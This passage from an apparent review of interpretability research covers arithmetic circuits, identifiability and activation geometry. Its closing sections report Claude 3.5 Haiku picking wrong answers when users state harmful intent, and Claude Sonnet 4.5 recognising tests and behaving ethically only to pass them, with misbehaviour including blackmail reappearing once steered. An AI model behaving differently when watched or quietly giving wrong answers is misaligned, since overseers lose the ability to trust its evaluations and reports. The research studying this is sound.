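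"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a clock algorithm for adding two numbers, but could not isolate the step that turns their two helices into the helix of the sum. A model could build the same helix by another method, as the dispute over small networks shows, so the geometry before and after the step does not determine how the model carries it out.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied the arithmetic circuits in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. In Llama 3 8B, they used activation patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on arithmetic. A few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and about 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP are enough to produce the answer. Most of these neurons follow simple rules.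 One, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No rule is sufficient alone, but many together raise the score of the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and deny that the model uses a single coherent algorithm.

The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule, but this figure is weaker evidence than it seems because they chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons. Their ablations are better evidence. Removing all neurons with one type of rule reduced accuracy on the sums that type applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less.

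The third account, Anthropic's attribution graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as about 92. The other uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to compute the last digit, 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Much of this is the same finding in different terms. A neuron for "the result ends in 5" follows a heuristic and also reads one position on the circle with period 10. Anthropic's last-digit path corresponds to the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and its size path to the circle with period 100 and the straight-line part of the helix. All three accounts are compatible with the finding in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) that several models have separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and that changing the units group alters only the last digit of the answer.

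Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the model first represents the sum and then reads its answer from that representation. In the simplest version of Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, by contrast, neurons in many layers respond to the original numbers and promote answers directly, although Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that pass information to later layers.

Researchers could test whether later layers read the answer from the helix or still work from 36 and 59. After the model has computed 36 + 59, they could turn the circles with periods 5 and 10 to the positions for a sum ending in 7, leaving the size and the original numbers unchanged. If later layers read the answer from the helix, the model should answer 97. If they still work from the original numbers, it should answer 95 or become uncertain. Anthropic's account also predicts 97, because the intervention would change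 the last-digit path but not the size path, so this experiment could not distinguish that account from the helix account.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came close to this test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the kind of calendar circle that Engels and colleagues found. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The calendar circle was present at the word "August" but appeared at the last token only several layers after the model had worked out the answer. Predicting the circuit from the circle, the most obvious geometry,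 would therefore have given the wrong result.

The addition happens mostly in the MLP of layer 18. Just before it, researchers could change the answer by changing either the starting month or the number of months to add. Just after it, changing the starting month worked far less often, so later layers depend mainly on the sum. This is evidence against a bag of heuristics that keeps using the original numbers. The evidence is less clear for ordinary addition, where the two numbers had already partly merged before this MLP.

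Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons in layer 18 that account for most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas removing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the vectors that a group writes sum to a vector pointing to the position of 22 on that circle. One neuron with period 2 responds when an even and an odd number are added, which looks like a heuristic when the neuron is considered alone, but the neuron also helps write to the circle with period 2.

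These neurons also suggest how the model might multiply. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two values read from the residual stream. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value varies with the starting month, day or hour, and the other varies with the amount to add. The clock requires products of this kind, but Feucht and colleagues did not show that the neurons compute its exact formula.

The researchers also steered the model by turning the circles to the positions for a new sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July, and the answers generally changed as predicted. However, they turned all the relevant circles together and had to make the change ten times larger than the original values. This suggests that other information in the model competes with the circles. Turning only some of the circles would show more directly how the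 model combines last digits with size.

### The same function with different geometry

Two networks can give identical answers and still arrange their activations differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions, where the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 = \left(W_2 Q^{-1}\right)\left(Q W_1\right)$$

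Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ changes the hidden activations, and replacing $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ exactly cancels the change in the output. Suppose a network takes two numbers and returns them unchanged, and its hidden vectors equal its inputs. The hidden vectors for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then at right angles. If $Q$ adds the second number to the first, these hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The new output weights subtract the second number from the first, so the output stays the same.

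A network can compute the same function with very different arrangements of its hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues showed this with a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arrange the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the correct outputs. Networks with the same hidden activations can also compute different functions if their output weights differ, so similar activations don't prove that two networks do the same thing.

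Training does not choose among these solutions at random, so the result does not make geometry arbitrary in practice. Braun and colleagues found that resistance to noise in the inputs does not force a network to use geometry that reflects its task, and neither does good generalisation. But resistance to noise in the weights does. If the weights change slightly, by $\delta W_1$ and $\delta W_2$, the output changes by about

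$$W_2\,\delta W_1\,x + \delta W_2\,h$$

where $h$ is the hidden vector. The error grows with the output weights and with the hidden activations, so a robust network has to keep both small. In the linear case, all the solutions that do this best have the same similarities between inputs. The researchers' simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. This might help to explain why separately trained networks so often develop similar shapes.

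### When similar representations imply the same interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, looked for conditions under which researchers can infer from representations that two models work in the same way. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their theorems set limits on the distance $d_{\text{interp}}$ between two interpretations:

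$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - s}{\text{Lip} + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + s + 2\omega$$

The distance $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the error that remains after researchers translate each model's representations into the other's as well as a linear map can. The term $s$ adds up the differences between the models' outputs and the errors in translating linearly between each model's layers and its output. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the networks that implement each interpretation can differ among themselves. The proofs make four main assumptions:

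- A small change in a circuit changes its representations by at most a fixed multiple, $\text{Lip}$.
- The two models' outputs differ by no more than a fixed amount on the task.
- The distance between two implementations depends only on a fixed set of observable components.
- Researchers can recover those components from the representations with an error below $\omega$.

The last assumption is the strongest, because it requires the representations to already contain the parts of the circuit that matter for the comparison.

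The left side of the formula implies that very different representations rule out a shared interpretation. If $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 1, $s$ is 0.2 and $\text{Lip}$ is 3, the interpretations are at least 0.2 apart. The opposite inference is weaker, because the interpretations can be up to $\kappa_1 + \kappa_2$ apart even if the representations match perfectly and all the errors are zero. This limit may rule out very little for an abstract interpretation such as "adds numbers on circles", which many different circuits implement.

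Sun and Toneva also turned the idea into a test. They make variants of each of two models by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether a variant's representations are closer to those of the model it came from than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if they always are and 1 if they are closer only half the time. They tried the test on hand-built transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their interpretations sort the list and two count duplicates. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01.

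Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on naming the recipient, as in the example of Mary, John and the milk. Earlier circuit studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected. To make the variants, however, they had to know which components were outside the circuit. The test can therefore extend circuit analysis from one model to another but cannot replace it. They also warn that linear comparisons may not suit representations that lie on complicated curves, such as the helices for numbers.

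### Finding a circuit from directions

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, make the most direct claim that geometry reveals circuits. Their hypothesis is that an answer, when a model processes it alone, produces activations that point along the directions the model would use to generate it. They give the model "Paris" and "Rome" separately and subtract the resulting vectors in the last layer to get a direction $\Delta r$. They then run "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and record the difference $\Delta o_c$ inside each component $c$. The component's score is

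$$S_c = \left\langle \Delta o_c,\; \frac{W_c^{T}\,\Delta r}{\lVert \Delta r \rVert} \right\rangle$$

where $W_c$ is the matrix through which the component writes to the residual stream. The score is high if the component pushes the stream from "Rome" towards "Paris". Similar products give the strengths of connections between components.

The researchers tested the method on naming the recipient, matching verbs to subjects, and multiple-choice questions. The table shows how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The number in brackets is for a leading gradient-based method.

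| Model | Naming the recipient | Subject and verb | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.06 (0.03) | 0.09 (0.05) | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.06 (0.05) | 0.09 (0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.04) |

The method scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on a second measure, how much of the task performance the circuit preserves. On the first measure, it did worse than the gradient method on every task, but often only slightly, even though it considers only the last token and ignores rescaling. Directions contain much of the information that researchers need to find important components.

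Steering with the directions also changed model behaviour. In the recipient-naming task, steering at full strength reduced the probability of the correct answer to 0.014, while activation patching reduced it to 0. Llama 3.2 1B expressed the requested emotion in 70 per cent of cases when steered and 53 per cent when prompted. But the results were uneven, and steering towards anger worked in only 25 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for prompting.

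Saurez and colleagues conclude that circuits are "fundamentally geometric structures". Their method searches for a circuit without gradients or interventions, but it relies on the model's weights, the outputs of its components and pairs of prompts chosen for the task. It can miss a component that the task requires if that component behaves the same way for both prompts in a pair. Like patching, it identifies which heads and MLPs matter without explaining what they compute.

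## Whether each method gives a single answer

Small networks that add numbers by representing them as points on circles can use either the clock or the pizza algorithm, and the circles in their embeddings don't show which. The general problem is a lack of identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. By analogy, a method of explanation is identifiable if only one explanation of a behaviour can pass its tests. When several conflicting explanations pass, passing is weak evidence for any one of them.

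### Counting explanations in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example was a network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, giving 18 connections.

Researchers first tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings.

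One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we put the dividing line between false and true at 0.25, and AND if we put it at 0.75. Both readings are accurate, but the next layer receives the activation itself, so each reading omits a distinction that the next layer can use.

The other strategy was to start with an algorithm and search the activations for its variables. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". A match counted as perfect if matching interventions on the network and the algorithm always gave the same output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, and most networks of other sizes also had many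 explanations:

| Strategy | Explanations of the XOR network | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

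The counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The 85 circuits must overlap heavily because the network has only 18 connections, and a sub-network that computes XOR on its own may not be what the intact network relies on. The result for the two algorithms is more troubling because they have different intermediate steps, and interventions, usually the best evidence available, could not distinguish between them.

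### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for the same task in language models. Much of their work examined how GPT-2 names the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary, John and the milk. Their search learns which connections between heads and MLPs to keep and sets the others to zero. It favours small circuits that can do the task alone and whose removal makes the model fail at it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

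The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. In 20 such searches, the circuits averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy, but all 20 had only 11 connections in common. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tasks also overlapped little.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the way components add their outputs in the residual stream. Many different sets of contributions can have nearly the same sum, and the model's answer stays the same as long as the sum favours the right name by enough. Suppose ten connections each add 1 to the right name's lead, and a lead of 4 is enough. Any four of them then make a working circuit, so there are 210 minimal circuits, and some pairs share no connections. It would be wrong to call any one of these circuits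 the mechanism, even though each is sufficient.

In the toy example, the six connections left after removing four are still enough. But when Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections were still in place. The second circuit is therefore not an independent backup. The 96 connections the two circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

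They also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31 per cent. When they excluded all three from the search, they found good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns but not for the whole task. So some parts of the model are harder to replace than the small overlaps suggest.

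There is also less room for rival circuits when a circuit has to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues found circuits that overlapped by as little as 6 per cent when they only had to choose the right name. The lowest overlap rose to 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They suspect that the extra shared connections serve predictions unrelated to the task.

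Some of the disagreement comes from the search methods. One gradient-based method returned different circuits for GPT-2 when only the names in the sentences changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, attribute this kind of instability to wide variation in a component's causal effect from one input to another, and to errors that the search methods add. As a result, small changes in the data or settings can produce a very different circuit. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. *Certified Circuits* (2026) seeks guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

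### Matching a network to any algorithm

When researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm, the translation from activations to the algorithm's variables is called an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if researchers may use any invertible map, however complicated. Their theorem has five assumptions:

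- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly, as long as the interventions only use values that come from other inputs.

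The second and third assumptions allow the map to produce agreement between the network and the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm first works out whether two objects match, and researchers copy this value from one input into another. The result is usually a combination of values that no single input would produce. The map must still turn this combination into an activation, and because the map can be any invertible function, that activation can be one that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The agreement then comes from the map, so it is not evidence about the network.

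Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the match between a small network and the obvious algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With flexible nonlinear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept.

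On the recipient-naming task, nonlinear maps matched Pythia models perfectly to a simple algorithm, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy during training.

Maps that exist in theory can be hard to learn in practice. The nonlinear maps did badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences, so testing a map on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

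Restricting the maps to linear ones makes the test informative again, because a network can fail it. But this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map and a more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of permitted maps and interventions as part of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, so they think it should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. They also noted in August 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained language model.

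*Parasite Features* (2026) describes how even linear maps can mislead researchers by joining causally unrelated features to imitate the variable they are looking for. In one test, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The maps at fault were more flexible than rotations, but rotations alone failed on some harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable unless researchers also assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

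### Angles that depend on the weights' coordinates

Activation geometry has a similar problem. Braun and colleagues proved for simple linear networks that the same function can have different geometry, and attention heads allow a similar freedom. A head's attention depends on the dot products between queries and keys, so any invertible change to the keys can be cancelled by an opposite change to the queries:

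$$q' = \Lambda q, \qquad k' = \Lambda^{-T} k, \qquad q' \cdot k' = q \cdot k$$

Here $\Lambda$ is any invertible matrix, and $\Lambda^{-T}$ is the transpose of its inverse. Suppose a head has two keys, and we triple the second number in each key and divide the second number in the query by three:

| | First key | Second key | Angle between keys | Distance between keys | Query | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
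| Before | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° | 2 | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 |
| After | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 143° | 6 | (2, 1/3) | 3 and 1 |

The matrices that produce the keys and queries can absorb this change, so the model's output is the same for every input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that angles between keys are properties of a particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. Rotary position encoding, a common way to represent token positions, permits fewer such changes but still enough to alter the angles. A method that saves memory by discarding keys that point in similar directions could therefore discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function.

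The problem also affects part of the account of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A change of this kind would preserve the dot products between counts and widths, which determine where a boundary head attends. But it might not preserve the cosine similarity of about 1 between the matching queries and keys, so the claim that the head rotates one curve onto the other is less secure.

Most studies of activation geometry examine the residual stream, which these changes do not affect. The freedom to rotate the stream, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes, does not affect claims about angles and distances, because rotations preserve both. The rescaling steps rule out stretching the stream unevenly.

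How much a geometric claim can survive depends on what it measures:

| If the weights can undo | These facts are safe | These may change |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear change | The number of dimensions, whether two subspaces intersect, whether a linear probe can read a variable | Angles, principal components, distances |
| Rotations and uniform rescaling | All of the above, plus angles, principal subspaces and nearest neighbours | Distances and lengths |
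| Rotations only | All of the above, plus distances and lengths | The values of individual coordinates |

One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, so their geometry is a real property of the model we have. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this but argues that researchers must show that the geometry recurs across training runs before drawing any wider conclusion.

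### Geometry that also appears at random

Some geometric patterns are common enough to appear by chance. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the authors' causal version of the linear representation hypothesis to categories and hierarchies. In their theory, the members of a category form the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon. The theory also predicts that hierarchies produce right angles, so the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". Park et al. confirmed these patterns for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

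In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each and found the same right angles and polytopes. Both patterns also appeared when they replaced the model's final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, with random numbers. The directions for "joy" and "sadness" were also perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposite.

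This is partly because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. The Gemma model has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and a typical angle is within a degree or two of 90.

Park et al. also measured angles after whitening, a transformation that stretches the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction. This pushes the vectors even closer to right angles. Suppose six token vectors, $a$ to $f$, all have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. We can invent a category that contains the first three and represent it by their sum. Its dot product with the difference between two members is

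$$(a + b + c) \cdot (a - b) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

whatever the tokens mean. Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the right angles are only approximate. The polytopes are just as unsurprising, because a random vector in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the region between a few others.

These controls don't refute the theory of Park et al., but they show that right angles and polytopes are poor evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, note that researchers have not compared some other published structures with random ones either. The objection is weaker for some shapes. For example, random vectors would not place 150 character counts in order along a curve that needs only six dimensions, though such a curve could still be a by-product.

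### Features that change and subspaces that recur

The features in a dictionary can also depend on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as present in another dictionary if any feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

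About 52 per cent of features were stable, appearing in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or groups of related meanings.

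After longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable. An older type of sparse autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied similar subspaces. This would happen if each dictionary used different axes for the same subspace, as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

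In GPT-2 the shared region is far less specific than a plane, because the unstable features spread over roughly 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Finding the same region again therefore doesn't narrow down what the model represents very much. The researchers also say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. For a small subspace with a known effect on behaviour, a claim about the whole subspace should be safer than a claim about one feature inside it.

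When the researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Some of the remaining features still scored highly on an automatic test of how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. Retraining the dictionary can therefore expose unreliable features that the description test would miss. For attribution graphs, whose nodes are also dictionary features, the equivalent check would be to train a second transcoder and see whether the same steps appear.

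### Redundancy and equivalent descriptions

Chen and colleagues found many circuits for the same task and still regard them as meaningful and causally relevant. They see each circuit as one of many ways the model can do the task. Earlier work had found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when researchers remove the main ones. Chen and colleagues think this redundancy goes further and is also present when the model runs normally. If they are right, a search that always returned the same small circuit would be misleading, because it would hide how widely the model spreads the task.

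Several descriptions can also be true at once. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but make identical predictions. The features and curves in Haiku may be two such descriptions. For someone who only wants to predict or control a model, the choice between descriptions may not matter.

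This defence works less well for the two XOR algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and the other doesn't, so they describe different intermediate steps in the network's computation. To rule out more competing explanations, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and that researchers should give a causal reason for anything they leave out. They doubt that simplicity is enough to decide between explanations, since always choosing the smallest circuit could mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra node.

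## What each kind of analysis can establish about behaviour

Several explanations can pass the same test, so researchers need to be careful about which claim they use it to support. They might claim that a model holds some information, that it uses the information on a particular input, that it reaches its output by certain steps, that changing something inside it will change its behaviour, or that a finding will hold on new inputs. These claims need different evidence, and circuits and activation geometry are not equally useful for all of them.

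| Claim | Circuit-level analysis | Activation-geometry analysis | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model holds this information | Can identify a feature or head that carries it | Usually the simplest approach, since a probe can read it from the activations | The probe works on new examples and does much worse when trained on random labels |
| The model uses it here | Shows which later parts read it | Identifies the direction or subspace to change | Replacing or erasing it on this input changes the output as predicted, and an equally large change elsewhere does not |
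| This is how the model reaches this output | Necessary, because the claim is about steps | Explains steps that work on quantities such as counts | Interventions on several steps have the predicted effects on later steps and on the output, and rival explanations fail the same tests |
| Changing this will change behaviour | Can help to choose what to change | Often enough, since it supplies a direction to add or remove | The change works on many prompts, does better than simple alternatives and has tolerable side effects |
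| This will hold on new inputs | Can predict which inputs will cause failures | Can show whether the same direction or shape recurs | Tests on kinds of input that played no part in finding the explanation |

Evidence for one claim often does not support another. Researchers could read a map of the word grid from Llama's activations and still disagree about whether the model used the map. Successful steering does not settle this kind of question either.

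Only a claim about the steps a model takes strictly requires a circuit. Networks that represent numbers on the same circles can add them in different ways, so the geometry of one layer doesn't show how the model reaches its answer. Different circuits can also pass the same test, so it is easier to show that a mechanism contributes to an output than to show that no other mechanism does.

An explanation that people can understand is not necessarily more reliable on new inputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Google DeepMind's team expected probes built from a few sparse-autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input because they are easier to interpret, but they mostly did not. A circuit can still suggest where a behaviour will fail. For example, the attention heads involved in predicting line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that "@@" would disrupt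 those predictions.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

If a user announces a plan to do harm with the answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question that it would otherwise get right. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this "harm pressure" in *Circuits Updates*, a series in which Anthropic's interpretability team shares preliminary results. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. The model answered every question correctly without the statement and 48.1 per cent correctly with it. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong option.

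The researchers considered three explanations:

- The statement changes which answer the model represents as correct.
- The model selects the correct answer, and a late layer swaps it for the other one.
- Something stops the model from selecting the correct answer in the first place.

A feature that normally activates on correct answers was weaker under harm pressure, but in 93 per cent of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. If the feature's label is right, the model therefore usually still represented the right answer.

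In ordinary multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to the incorrect option instead. This is evidence against a late swap, in which the heads would still attend to the correct option and the model would switch the answers afterwards. A consistent late swap would also have pushed accuracy far below 50 per cent.

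That left interference with attention. A head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving aside rescaling and reconstruction errors,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(W_Q\, d_i\right) \cdot \left(W_K\, e_j\right)$$

Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and direction of feature $i$ at the attending position, and $b_j$ and $e_j$ are those of feature $j$ at the position it could attend to. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices.

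Query-side features for needing a multiple-choice answer combine with key-side "correct answer" features to raise the attention score. Under harm pressure, a query-side refusal feature also combines with key-side harm-detection features to lower the score. The researchers call this refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because, on other texts, it activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative.

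Some made-up numbers show how the two effects could compete. Suppose that the correct option seems more harmful than the incorrect one, because it contains the information that the user could misuse, and that the head chooses only between these two options:

| Situation | Score of correct option | Score of incorrect option | Attention to correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 0 | 95% |
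| Harmful intent | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| Harmful intent, refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Harmful intent, incorrect option made to seem more harmful | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 88% |

In the real model, steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent. The researchers got the same result when they changed only the feature's contribution to the queries of some middle-layer heads. The narrower intervention is better evidence for the mechanism, because weakening refusal everywhere could restore the answers in many ways.

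The weights also showed that the feature's interaction with the harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" features was negligible, which ruled out the natural guess that it works by acting against them.

If this account is right, making the incorrect option seem more harmful should also help the model. Strengthening the harm-detection feature on that option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but weakening the same feature on the correct option did not consistently help. Goel and colleagues suggest that several harm features may contribute. In the made-up example, if the −4 came from eight features contributing −0.5 each, suppressing one would only produce a tie. The researchers also found that the parts of the activations their dictionary fails to reconstruct interact with the refusal feature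 in ways they have not worked out. The circuit is therefore well supported as a main cause of the wrong answers, but it is incomplete.

There is less evidence that the mechanism applies elsewhere. The researchers searched for other features that interact negatively with refuse-and-redirect and found one that represents users listing medical symptoms. The model usually tells these users to see a doctor. They saw a similar pattern when a user wanted a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a real one. Both findings need further testing. The base model, which has not been trained to act as an assistant, still scored 100 per cent with the harmful statements. Assistant training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

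### A direction for recognising tests

Researchers can sometimes control a behaviour without knowing the steps behind it. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

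Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for a direction that separated tests from real use. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains, they compared the activations on a prompt saying that the model was in a test with those on a prompt saying that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference during the tests:

$$h' = h - \alpha\left(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}}\right)$$

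where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model now behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The direction came from a single pair of prompts but affected a whole set of tests, so this is good evidence that changing it changes behaviour, including on inputs unlike the original pair.

The steering result is weaker evidence about how Sonnet 4.5 would behave with real users. Subtracting the direction may have had side effects, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes ruling these out as a core difficulty. Several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so what the model writes about tests is a poor measure of whether an intervention has removed their influence. The direction also does not explain how the model recognises a test or how this recognition affects its choices.

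Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple vector. Nanda concludes from such results that autoencoders are generally useful when researchers don't know what is going on and need ideas, but that steering vectors and linear probes are better at detecting or changing a concept researchers can already name. For example, researchers studying invented answers came across autoencoder features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made models invent answers to questions they would otherwise have declined, or say "I don't know" to easy ones.

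A direction can also help separate an ability from the decision to use it. In another project, researchers compared a reasoning model, trained to write out long chains of thought, with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders its work. The base model could continue fairly well from "Wait" but was bad at judging when to write it. The researchers let the base model write the text, used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider, and triggered the reconsideration with a steering vector. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports the idea that the base model already had much of the ability, although the steering vector alone could not determine when to use it.

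### Predicting which features will steer

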